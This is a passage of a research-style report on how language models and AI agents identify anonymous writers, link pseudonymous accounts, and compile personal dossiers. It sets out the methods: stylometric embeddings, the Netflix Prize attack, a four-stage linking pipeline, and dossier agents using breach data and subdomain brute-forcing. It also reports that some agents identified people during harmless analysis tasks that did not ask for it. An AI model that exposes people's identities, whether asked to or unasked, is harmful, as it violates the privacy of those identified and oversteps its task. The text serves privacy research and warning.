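Stylometry traditionally counts features that writers choose without much thought. Function words such as "the", "but" and "which" occur in texts on any subject, and people use them at different rates. Writers also have habits of syntax, such as tramline7's tendency to leave out "I". Short sequences of characters, often three to five long, capture spelling, word endings and punctuation at once.

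*Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) describes how the field moved from such counts to learned embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Training brings the lists for texts by the same author closer together and pushes those for different authors apart. A common way to compare two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

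similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the texts are by the network's measure. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could check. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested an exception, LISA, which produces 768 numbers between 0 and 1. Each is the estimated probability that the text has a nameable property, such as simple language or a negative tone.

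Another approach measures how predictable a text is. Stropkay and Chen (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained a separate language model on each author's works and tested how well each model predicted text it had not seen. The measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise per word:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(wordᵢ | the words before it)

The model with the lowest loss indicates the most likely author. Stropkay and Chen also trained versions on only function words, only content words, and only parts of speech, which makes it possible to compare how much each reveals.

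### Same author, or which author?

Verification is the task of deciding whether two texts have the same author, and attribution is the task of deciding which of many people wrote a text. In *AuthBench*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) tested 47 neural models on texts by 153,825 people in ten languages and found that a method can do well at verification but badly at attribution.

The best model for verification, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters, had an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning that at one setting it wrongly accepted 7.6% of pairs by different authors and wrongly rejected 7.6% of pairs by the same author. For attribution, each model had to search 21,808 texts for others by the same author. The best model placed a correct text among its top five for only 26% of queries. The two results are consistent because, with a 7.6% error rate, the verification model would wrongly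 accept about 1,650 texts if it compared one text with all 21,808.

More candidates make attribution harder, but accuracy figures can exaggerate the effect because random guessing also becomes less accurate. Habib and colleagues asked small open-weight models to choose between bloggers, and the best model's accuracy fell from 43% with three candidates to 8% with fifteen, compared with 33% and 7% for random guessing. The models had only a label for each blogger and no writing samples, so they had almost no basis for choosing in either case. Results can be very different when models have samples. Habib and colleagues cite a 2024 test by Huang, Chen and Shu in which models received one sample per candidate. GPT-4 reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 84%, while the open-weight model Mistral reached 11%.

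Longer texts are much easier to attribute. In *AuthBench*, Llama 3.1 put a correct text in its top five for 14% of texts of up to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words), 20% of those with 11 to 100, 44% of those with 101 to 500 and 54% of longer ones. A typical forum comment has between 11 and 500 tokens.

Genre makes an even larger difference. The best success rate was 84% for research papers, 24% for social media and 9% for media reviews. Investigators often face a different problem, where the known writing is in one genre and the anonymous text is in another. Two journalists' experiments with Claude Opus 4.7 hint at how much harder this makes attribution. Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that the model named her from 125 unpublished words about a television series. The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026),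 tried chapters of her unpublished novels, and the model needed 1,441 words of a romance and 1,132 of a science fiction story. A columnist's fiction seems to take more text to recognize, though two writers are too few to show how much more.

### When the topic gives the author away

The 84% for research papers is probably due largely to their subjects. A chemist who wrote about one catalyst last year will often write about it again, so a program can attribute the new paper correctly by matching only the catalyst. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning* calls this the content-confound problem. It is a flaw for researchers trying to measure style, because the program may fail when an author changes subject and may mistake two people in the same field for one.

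An investigator can use a text's topic as evidence of who wrote it, since few people know much about any specialized subject. But if the topic was already used to narrow the list of suspects, it shouldn't be used again to choose among them. For example, if the suspects are the forty people on a laboratory's night shift, any of them could have written an anonymous complaint about the lab's centrifuge. A program that picks one of them because the complaint mentions the centrifuge has no evidence for that person over the others.

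Topic alone can reveal a lot about who wrote a paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave models the titles and abstracts of papers published after the models' training, with five experts in the field as possible authors. The models narrowed the choice to a few of the five more efficiently than people did, even without stylistic clues or citations. Gloire and Mitra conclude that the way researchers choose and frame problems can help identify them.

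Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested how much easier it is to identify a paper's author from its text than from its topic alone. They used 34 recent papers on language processing and counted any co-author as a correct answer. Given five keywords about the topic and asked for two researchers who work on it, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author of 12% of the papers. This rose to 53% when the model was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked who wrote it. The last increase doesn't come from style alone, since a full paper also contains methods, examples and references to the authors' earlier work.

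Reviewers can reveal their identity by citing their own work. In a set of 1,559 signed peer reviews from scientific journals, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest.

### Naming an author from a single text

The strongest models can now identify some authors without a list of suspects or samples of the suspects' writing. In their main tests, Desai and colleagues gave each model one text, without web access, and asked who wrote it. Their best evidence comes from 15,136 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

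The models must have known these reviewers from other writing, probably largely their papers, so the result is also evidence that models can recognize a writer across genres. When Desai and colleagues added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt, Fable's accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Only 84% of those reviews had an author on the list, so the model identified about nine in ten of the authors it could have.

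Machine learning researchers publish a lot, and models contain a lot of information about their field, so Reddit gives a better idea of the risk to other people. Fable named the right username for 31% of recent comments, but the rate depended heavily on how much the user had posted in the same forum over the previous year. It was 2% for users with no posts, 13% for those with up to 50 and 69% for those with more than 500. The rate also varied by forum, with 79% in one about the programming language C++ and 13% in one about anthropology. These comments already had usernames attached, and a username is not a legal name, so the people at risk are those who write unsigned texts or use a second account. Matching accounts at scale would also expose second accounts.

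A model that is right only 31% of the time can still be dangerous, because its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. On the public texts, Fable was right 27% of the time. Its confidence was 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Someone who kept only those answers would get about 22 correct names and 3 wrong ones from every 100 texts, which is about four-fifths of all its correct names.

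Repeating the same question helps less. When Fable was run five times on the Reddit comments, it gave the same name every time for about 33% of the comments and the correct name every time for 25% of the comments. A name given in all five runs was therefore correct about three-quarters of the time.

The writer's fame affects accuracy more than anything else in these tests. Fable identified the writer of 4% of recent stories by people without a profile on the book site Goodreads, and of all those by people whose books had more than 10,000 ratings. Desai and colleagues also asked models to rate their familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0, and for 76% of those by people it rated 3.

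More reasoning can help a model recognize lesser-known writers. On Reddit accounts that Fable knew only a little, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, but the increase suggests that a model may know more about obscure writers than its quick answers show.

### The Buterin challenge

In a 2026 challenge, AI identified Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, as the author of an anonymous contribution to an Ethereum proposal. The success is easy to believe given the results above, since Buterin has written publicly about Ethereum for more than a decade and very few people could contribute to such a proposal.

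The same two facts limit what anyone can conclude from it. If 50 people could plausibly have written the contribution, a random guess would be right 2% of the time, but a model need not guess at random. A model that answers "Buterin" to any thoughtful text about Ethereum would also have succeeded, without recognizing anything about how he writes.

Telling the two explanations apart would require giving the model one anonymous text by each of the other 49 people. If it named Buterin for ten of those as well as for his own, the answer "Buterin" would be right once in eleven times. If it never named him wrongly and identified most of the others, that would be good evidence that it recognizes individual writers. Piper's experiment shows why the wrong answers matter. Given the same 125 words, ChatGPT and Gemini named two other well-known commentators. If she had been one of them, the model would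 have seemed to recognize her writing even though its method was faulty.

The challenge shows that a famous author in a small field can't count on anonymity, even when the text is unsigned. It can't establish a success rate, because it is a single case and failed attempts to unmask someone attract less attention. It is also weak evidence about an unknown developer making a first contribution. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the models hardly ever identified unfamiliar writers.

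### Rewriting a text as a disguise

Writers can try to avoid being identified by having a model rewrite their text before they post it. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) points out that ordinary paraphrasing may leave the author's style intact. Authorship obfuscation instead rewrites a text specifically to make its author harder to identify, while keeping the text useful.

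Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite the texts, then had Opus 5.5 and Argon guess the authors again. Accuracy on private peer reviews fell from about 41% to 15%. Opus's accuracy fell less on Reddit, from 17% to 10%, and on research papers, from 35% to 31%. This is what you would expect if the models rely partly on content, which a faithful rewrite has to preserve. Rewriting protected well-known authors the least. For 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus, it named the right writer for 32 before the rewriting and for an average of 27.5 after it. Fable, the strongest model in the main tests, was not included in this one, so rewriting may protect less against it.

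*Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) examined how the protection varies from one user to another. Users can learn little from an average about how well they are protected themselves, and they can't know whether a rewritten text hides their identity unless they can test it against a strong model.

Having AI write the whole text seems to hide the author much better. A commercial detector classed about half of the signed journal reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer of only 1% to 4% of these. These reviews may contain less of the reviewer's own thinking as well as less of their style. Readers may also notice that AI wrote the text, since Fable recognized AI prose in 81% of texts in which a model had written or reworked a person's ideas.

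Masking names doesn't solve the problem either. Du and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove people, places, organizations, events and numbers from the tweets of 100 celebrities. AutoProfiler then inferred profiles from the masked tweets, and GPT-4 named 92% of the account owners from those profiles, down from 98% without masking. Celebrities are the easiest people for a model to name, but the remaining clues would also help to profile someone unknown. If tramline7 masked the name of the city and had a model polish every sentence, the post would still describe night shifts, a broken centrifuge and starting university in 2019.

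A writer can also do little about what a model has already learned. Deleting old posts keeps them out of future searches but doesn't change the models already trained on them.

The same knowledge allows a model to forge a user's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked it for two comments in that user's style. Among the 166 accounts that Opus had extensive knowledge of and could recognize from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the target for 74 (45%). The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool a person or another system. But if someone wanted to frame tramline7 for the leak at the hospital, they could easily produce an anonymous message in tramline7's style, and a style match could not show who had sent it.

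## Linking a pseudonymous account to a person

Researchers were linking anonymous records to their owners long before language models existed. In October 2006, two months after the AOL release, the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It removed subscribers' names and left only ratings and dates. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find their records reliably, because it had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

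*Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that removing names from Netflix subscribers' film ratings did not make the subscribers anonymous. The method, now known as the Netflix Prize attack, can identify a subscriber's record from a few films they have watched, with approximate ratings and dates, which a colleague could learn in casual conversation.

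### The Netflix Prize attack

The attack scores every anonymous record by how well it fits the known films. Agreement on an obscure film counts for more than agreement on a popular one, because each film has a weight:

weight = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated the film)

Suppose tramline7 has reviewed three films on the forum, and a rental service has published three anonymous records, A, B and C. A tick means the record contains the film with a similar rating and date. The weights use base-10 logarithms.

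| Film | Raters | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Comedy | 10,000 | 0.25 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Tram documentary | 100 | 0.50 | | ✓ | |
| **Score** | | | **0.45** | **0.70** | **0.25** |

A and B each share two films with tramline7, but B scores higher because so few people have rated the documentary. The attack names the best record only if it stands clear of the second-best, which it measures as:

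eccentricity = (best score − second-best score) / standard deviation of all scores

B's eccentricity is 1.4, below the threshold of 1.5, so the attack gives no answer. If tramline7 then reviews another film that only 100 people have rated, and B's record also contains that film, B's score rises to 1.20 and its eccentricity to 1.8, which is enough for the attack to name B.

In the real data, a true match usually stands out much more, because people's viewing habits overlap so little. Most subscribers shared no more than half of their combined films with any other subscriber. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough to single out 68%.

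Netflix had published the records of only about one subscriber in eight, so the attack also had to detect when the target's record was missing from the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the target's record and running the attack again. When the attacker knew enough of the target's films, the attack usually returned no match.

They also tried the attack on users of the film site IMDb, but only on a few dozen because the site's terms of service restricted bulk collection. The attack matched two of them to Netflix records, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while nearly all the others scored 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, and the sample was too small to show how many IMDb users the attack could find. But a match could do harm, because one of the Netflix records contained ratings that suggested its owner's politics and religion, which the owner's public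 reviews did not reveal.

### The same attack without the algorithm

Ko and colleagues tested whether an agent could do this matching from a plain-language instruction. They gave GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 a pool of 1,000 Netflix records and a fragment of one subscriber's history, with some ratings changed by one star and the dates shifted by up to three weeks. The agents could write and run code but had no web access. The table shows how often each method found the right record.

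| Films known | Netflix Prize attack | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56–60% | 79% | 53% |
| 4 | about 91% | 95% | 97% |
| 6 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 8 | 98–99% | 99% | 97% |

With four or more films, the agents did about as well as the purpose-built algorithm. GPT-5 was clearly ahead with two films, although part of its lead may come from guessing more readily. The original attack abstains when no record stands out, and this test did not penalize wrong answers. The pool was also about 480 times smaller than the one Netflix released.

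With structured data, a language model mainly removes the need for an expert. The old algorithm was already accurate, but it needed a table of films, ratings and dates. Language models make a larger difference with ordinary text, which is most of what people post online.

### Four stages for ordinary text

Lermen and colleagues kept the structure of the Netflix Prize attack but used language models throughout. Their pipeline has four stages.

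**Extract.** A model reads an account's posts, discards generic remarks and writes a short profile of the traits that would distinguish its owner. It favors lasting traits, such as a profession, a city or a serious hobby. For tramline7, it would keep the hospital laboratory and drop the broken centrifuge, which is a temporary detail. This stage replaces the ready-made table that Netflix supplied, so the method can work on text from almost any platform.

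**Search.** The system computes an embedding of each profile and finds the candidates whose embeddings are most similar to the pseudonymous account's. Embeddings capture meaning as well as wording, so "runs blood samples overnight" and "biomedical technician" can have similar embeddings even though they share no words. Comparing embeddings takes little enough compute to cover a very large pool, but the top result is often wrong. In one test on Reddit users, the right person came first about 60% of the time and was among the first 15 about 80% of the time.

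In the **Reason** step, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the most likely candidate. It can detect contradictions that a similarity score would miss. For example, a candidate who graduated in 1995 is unlikely to be tramline7, who started university in 2019. To save money, the researchers sometimes had a cheap model choose from 100 candidates and a stronger one check only that choice.

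The **Calibrate** step measures confidence so that the system can abstain on weak matches, as the eccentricity rule does in the Netflix Prize attack. The simplest option is to ask the model for a confidence score. The researchers also tried a tournament, in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and picked the more plausible one. The results were used to rank all the matches. A tournament needs many targets, so it is more useful for bulk surveillance than for stalking one victim.

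### Tests with known answers

Measuring accuracy requires knowing who owns each account, which a pseudonym hides. Lermen and colleagues got around this by finding people who had publicly linked two accounts and removing those links, and by splitting single accounts in two and trying to match the halves.

The first dataset started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had Hacker News accounts. The task was to find each person's account among about 89,000. Someone who knows a colleague's name and wants to read the colleague's pseudonymous posts would face the same task.

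The second dataset covered 5,000 Reddit users and split each user's comments into an earlier and a later half, a year apart. The pool held 10,000 later halves, including those of 5,000 other users. The split resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one.

The table gives recall at two levels of precision. The classical method is an adaptation of the Netflix Prize attack.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit halves, 90% precision | Reddit halves, 99% precision |
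|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Extract, search and reason | – | – | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

At 99% precision, the full pipeline correctly matched about 445 of the 987 Hacker News accounts and made four or five wrong matches. Lowering the precision to 90% would add about 90 correct matches and about 55 wrong ones. An employer looking for an anonymous critic might accept the additional errors, even though they would harm the people wrongly accused.

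The 0.1% for the classical method may understate what it can do, because the researchers reduced each person on Hacker News to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. Many people share these attributes, which lack the dates and ratings that made Netflix records so distinctive. The comparison shows that the classical method transfers badly to ordinary text, although a better adaptation might have narrowed the gap.

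The third dataset made the comparison fairer to the classical method. It covered 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. A language model converted their comments into lists of films with estimated ratings and dates, and both methods used these lists. At 99% precision, the pipeline's recall was 2.8% and the classical method's was 0%.

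Recall depended heavily on how many films a user had discussed in both places. At 90% precision, it was as follows:

| Films in common | Users | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

The pipeline could see only these users' taste in films, but nearly half of the most talkative users were still identifiable. Most users were far less exposed, and about half had only one film in common between the two places.

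The pipeline's recall fell slowly as the pool of accounts grew. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 Hacker News accounts and 55% with 89,000, a drop of about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase. If that trend continued, recall would be about 48% with a million accounts, but nobody has tested a pool that large.

### Real second accounts are harder

The Hacker News users in these tests had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their accounts, so they had little reason to keep their working lives out of their comments. The researchers removed direct identifiers before the test, but left in mentions of employers, local businesses and colleagues' names. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably mention fewer of these.

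Both halves of a split account come from one person using one username, who had no reason to behave differently in each. People who open a second account often do so to discuss something they keep out of the first, such as an illness or a grievance against an employer. The selection rules also favored easy cases. Every user in the film test had at least one film in common across the two halves, and everyone in the before-and-after test had written at least 100 comments in each half.

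Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary accounts, since a well-calibrated system would abstain when it finds too little evidence. That is plausible but has not been tested on people who were hiding their identity. Even if the error rate stayed the same, precision would fall when fewer targets have a match in the pool.

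Memory could also have helped the models, because their training data probably included Hacker News and Reddit. More reasoning effort improved the results, which the researchers take as evidence that memory alone can't explain them. But more reasoning may also improve recall, since in tests by Desai and colleagues it helped a model recognize obscure Reddit users without web access. LinkedIn profiles are less likely to have been in the training data, which makes the Hacker News result harder to explain by memory.

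Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, show how much such results depend on the material. They matched people's later chatbot conversations to their earlier ones, using embeddings but no reasoning stage, and included people with no earlier conversations to match. An AI company would hold these prompts, so the test provides little direct evidence about public posts. At a setting that wrongly linked 10% of the people without a match, the method correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of general chatbot users and for 50% to 75% of a group of about 30 programmers using coding agents. The programmers had about four times as many conversations each and tended to return to the same projects.

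### Searching the open web

The pipeline needs a list of candidates, but an agent with web search can look for candidates itself. Lermen and colleagues' agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users in the test described earlier, but it did less well on Reddit.

The researchers chose 25 people whose usernames in academic forums contained their real names, then removed those names. The agent identified 13 of the people correctly and 5 wrongly. Of 36 people who had asked for comments on their résumés in a forum for software engineers, it identified 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. The engineers were probably harder to identify because many of their posts were about generic career problems, such as complaints about job interviews, that almost anyone in the field could have written.

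This kind of agent gives one set of answers, so the researchers could not trade recall for precision as they did with the pipeline. They also couldn't tell how much of its success came from the language model and how much from the search engine.

In Ko and colleagues' rerun of the AOL case, described earlier, some people were identified because they had searched for their own business's domain or license, which appeared in public registers, and others because they had looked up an unusual creative project or competition that had its own page. Once a name is attached to a search history, every other search in it is linked to that person, including searches about illness, debt or divorce.

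The same researchers also tested the agent on 30 anonymized ChatGPT conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. The agent named one person, correctly. For most of the other conversations, it narrowed the search only to a broad category of people. The sample is tiny, but unlike in the AOL case, the researchers could check the name against a list of possible users.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

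In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews its AI had conducted with professionals about their use of AI. The 125 interviews with scientists were unusually revealing because the interviewer asked each participant to describe a recent research project from first idea to final result. Anthropic had redacted some details, but a published project can identify its authors as well as their names would.

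Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had a model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, then had an agent search for the publications. The agent reported very high confidence for seven interviews. Li read those transcripts alongside the papers and accepted six, because their methods, timelines and team structures matched in detail. In the seventh case, the paper was probably still under review. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

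Finding a paper does not always identify the interviewee. A doctoral thesis has one author, so finding it identifies the person, but a paper with five authors leaves five candidates unless the interviewee's role is clear from the transcript. Some of the six successes therefore ended with a short list of candidates.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews. It named 11 people, but the researchers rejected two because details in the transcripts contradicted their public profiles, leaving nine. Ko and colleagues counted six people identified by a third agent, but they can't say whether these are the same six that Li found, because neither study disclosed any names.

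All these counts are based on the researchers' own judgment, because no participant has confirmed a match. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) later applied Li's approach to all 1,250 transcripts and found 53 with evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as a paper's authors.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used a stricter rule. The first pass returned 124 high-confidence answers, but 60 only identified the published dataset as the source of the transcript, and three named an organization. The researchers then repeated the search up to four times for each remaining candidate and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the transcripts. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but it can't catch an error the agent makes every time, such as always choosing the better known of two researchers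 who work on the same problem.

A correct match could hurt the participants. Some scientists had criticized their collaborators or admitted doubts about their own technical skills. Others described uses of AI that their institutions or journals might not allow. Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed that the raw transcripts could be published and had been told not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

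### Interviews with known identities

Wen and Li had a model write 822 synthetic interviews based on real people, so that the correct identity behind each one was known. They chose people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question-and-answer sessions, collected facts from the web pages these people had linked to, and had the model include those facts in interviews about AI at work. They then removed names and other direct identifiers, and blocked search results from the original forum.

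The five best configurations named the right person for 47% to 48% of the interviews. The scoring was lenient, because a response counted as correct if any of its suggested names was right. For the six strongest configurations, precision rose to 89% to 97% when only the names marked as high confidence were considered, so a searcher could discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

The researchers also distinguished identifications made from memory from those made through search. Without web access, three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% of the people. With access, two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, often searched for the right name before any result had mentioned it. When the researchers reran those cases without web search, the models named the right person about 80% of the time, compared with 18% to 25% for people whose names had first appeared in a search result.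 About half of these two models' successes seem to have started with a name recalled from memory, which the search then confirmed.

The hardest part was finding a page about the person, which even the best configuration did for only 53% of the interviews. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models gave it in 91% of cases. In the remaining cases, they usually named the wrong person instead of abstaining.

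Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest. On average, the models correctly named 51% of professors and 6% of actors with high confidence. A professor's employer, subject and publications are easy to search and together identify one person, while many actors can have a credit for the same film.

Removing named entities, such as companies and places, gave limited protection. On 143 interviews that at least one configuration had already solved, average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still found the right person in 85% of them. The remaining clues were often ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a length of time.

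The 48% rate is probably higher than the risk to an average interviewee. Everyone in the test had a public web presence, and 350 of the 822 were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. The interviews were also built from web pages that the agents could find, so they probably matched those pages more closely than a real conversation would. The much lower rate for Anthropic's real interviews may be a better guide to the risk for ordinary professionals, though a weaker model did most of that search.

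### Identifying people without being asked

In all the tests so far, the goal was to identify someone. Ko and colleagues built the InferLink benchmark to find out whether agents also link anonymous records to people during tasks that don't call for it. Each case has two ten-row tables, one of identified people and one of anonymous records, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain rare values that reveal the match.

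In one case, a company has a list of customers with their purchases and a separate log of anonymous product reviews. The researchers gave the agent the same two tables with each of three requests. The harmless request was to determine whether people who write reviews spend more. The second was to find any customer who appears in both tables. The third was to find a particular customer's anonymous record.

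The table shows how often the agent identified the right person, averaged over 60 cases for each request.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a particular person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to a person in about three-quarters of the harmless tasks. An analyst who wanted a sales report could receive an anonymous reviewer's identity with it and pass both on to a manager. GPT-5 rarely made this link in the harmless tasks but found the person 85% of the time when asked, so the difference between the two models on those tasks is mostly in behavior rather than skill.

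The benchmark makes such linkage more likely than it would be in most office work. The researchers kept only tasks that required both tables, and matching the rows is a natural first step in combining them. The match is also easy to spot with ten rows and two rare values in common. The results show that an agent may identify someone without being told to, but they don't measure how often this happens with real company data, where thousands of rows may contain near-duplicates and errors.

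Claude 4.5 almost never refused direct requests. GPT-5 refused more than 10% of them in only one condition, where it refused a quarter of requests to find a particular person from places and times. Ko and colleagues suspect that combining a named target with locations looked like tracking, whereas matching the same person by shopping habits looked like routine analysis. Instructing the agents to protect privacy greatly reduced linkage but made them somewhat worse at their ordinary work.

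## Investigating a person from a name or a face

An investigation of a known person starts with the name that deanonymization tries to find. A colleague who already knows tramline7's legal name from the hospital's staff list may want to learn what tramline7 doesn't mention at work, such as a home address, a former marriage or the forum account.

Investigating a person from a name or a face uses many of the same search techniques as deanonymization, but it puts more people at risk. Even people who have never posted anonymously can be targets, because employers, schools and registries routinely publish names. Success is also harder to score, because a dossier may contain hundreds of true statements and still omit the most important fact.

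### An agent that writes dossiers

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. The agent starts with a name and enough extra information to tell the person from namesakes, according to Antipov (2026) in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*. It then searches, compares scattered facts, tests its guesses and writes up the result with almost no human help.

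The agent uses social networks, public registries, photographs and commercial databases, including services that search data from past breaches. It has no access to closed government or company systems. Breach data is a borderline case of public information, because anyone can pay to search it, but it was stolen and the people in it never chose to publish it.

Some of the agent's methods go beyond web search. It brute-forces subdomains, trying many possible addresses under a web domain to find pages that nothing links to. It also infers time zones from Git, which programmers use to record changes to their code. Git stores the author's local time with each change, so if the time zone shifts by six hours for two weeks in August, the author was probably traveling.

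Antipov reports that other unexpected findings came from old posts and from material that relatives and acquaintances had put online. Being careful about one's own posts is therefore only a partial defense. Even if tramline7 deletes every post, an aunt's public photo album may still show who came to the wedding.

爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) reports that the researchers did not release the details of how the agent works because of the risk of misuse. That makes it harder for others to repeat the study or find out which part of the system contributes most.

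### The contest with private investigators

To compare the agent with professionals, Paleka and colleagues hired three private investigators, who charged an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent had to answer 88 questions about seven volunteers, covering their families, relationships, homes and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services. Antipov gives these results:

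| | Average cost of an investigation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators, after about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, smaller budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

The agent matched the investigators at about one-eighteenth of the cost. With the larger budget, it answered about 69 questions, while the investigators averaged about 48, and it cost a quarter as much as they did.

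The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could. If those 15 are among the 69, at least one investigator answered each of the other 54 or so. Professionals could therefore find most of what the agent found, and the agent's main advantage was that it cost less.

The contest's conditions favored the agent. Investigators normally interview people, visit places and consult records that aren't online, and the contest allowed none of this. It also tested the investigators at only one budget, half a day of work. The agent's score rose by 23 percentage points when it had more money to spend, and the investigators' scores might also have risen if they had worked for two days.

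The sample is also small. Each volunteer accounts for about 12 or 13 questions, or 14 percentage points of the total score, so one person whose life happened to suit the agent's methods could account for more than half of its 23-point lead. The difference in cost is less sensitive to the small sample because the costs differ by a factor of eighteen.

The saving depends on how much checking the client wants. If a person at $72 an hour spends one hour verifying the agent's $16 report, the total comes to $88, and the agent's cost advantage falls from about 18 times to about three. An employer or a court ought to pay for that hour, but a stalker or a scammer may skip the check and keep the whole saving.

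### What the volunteers learned about themselves

The contest tested whether the agent could answer questions set in advance. In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote open-ended dossiers on about 140 volunteers, who had given informed consent. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire.

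The volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% found at least one fact that they thought would be extremely hard to discover, and the median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings. Their median estimate of how long a person would need to produce something comparable was 30 hours, although 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all.

爱范儿 calculates that 30 hours at the investigators' rate would cost about $2,200, or 22 times the price of a dossier. That ratio is weaker evidence than the contest's because it relies on guesses by people who mostly don't investigate others for a living. Still, the two ratios are close, so a roughly twentyfold cost reduction is plausible for online research.

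Some findings were very personal. The agent worked out the dates of one volunteer's relationships with a former and a current partner and found that they overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this and had thought the affair was well hidden. Another volunteer's dossier contained a home address that, as far as the volunteer knew, appeared nowhere online. The agent also linked pseudonymous accounts to their owners, so an investigation that starts from a person's name can reveal what they wrote under a pseudonym.

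Other findings concerned people who had not volunteered. One dossier revealed a family tie to a senior military officer, another mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution, and a third described a father's disappearance years earlier, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about. Of those who completed the questionnaire, 27% thought the information could seriously harm them or people close to them.

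A volunteer can judge whether a statement is true but may not notice what the agent failed to find, so the rating of 8.2 out of 10 is weak evidence of completeness. A volunteer might also deny an embarrassing statement that is true. About 50 of the 140 people did not complete the questionnaire, and their dossiers may have been duller or more upsetting. People with a lot to hide may also be less willing to volunteer, in which case 27% would understate the risk to everyone else.

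### Investigating everyone instead of a suspect

The low price changes whom it makes sense to investigate. Suppose the hospital wants to know which of the forty people on the night shift leaked its patient records. Thirty hours of professional work on each of them would cost about $86,000, so the hospital would first look for evidence pointing to one or two people. At $100 each, it could order dossiers on all forty for $4,000 and read them for a motive.

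That would be a poor way to find the culprit. Among forty people, several will probably have debts, a grievance against a manager or a friend who works for a newspaper, and none of these shows who copied the records. But the hospital would learn about the debts, illnesses and affairs of at least 39 innocent people.

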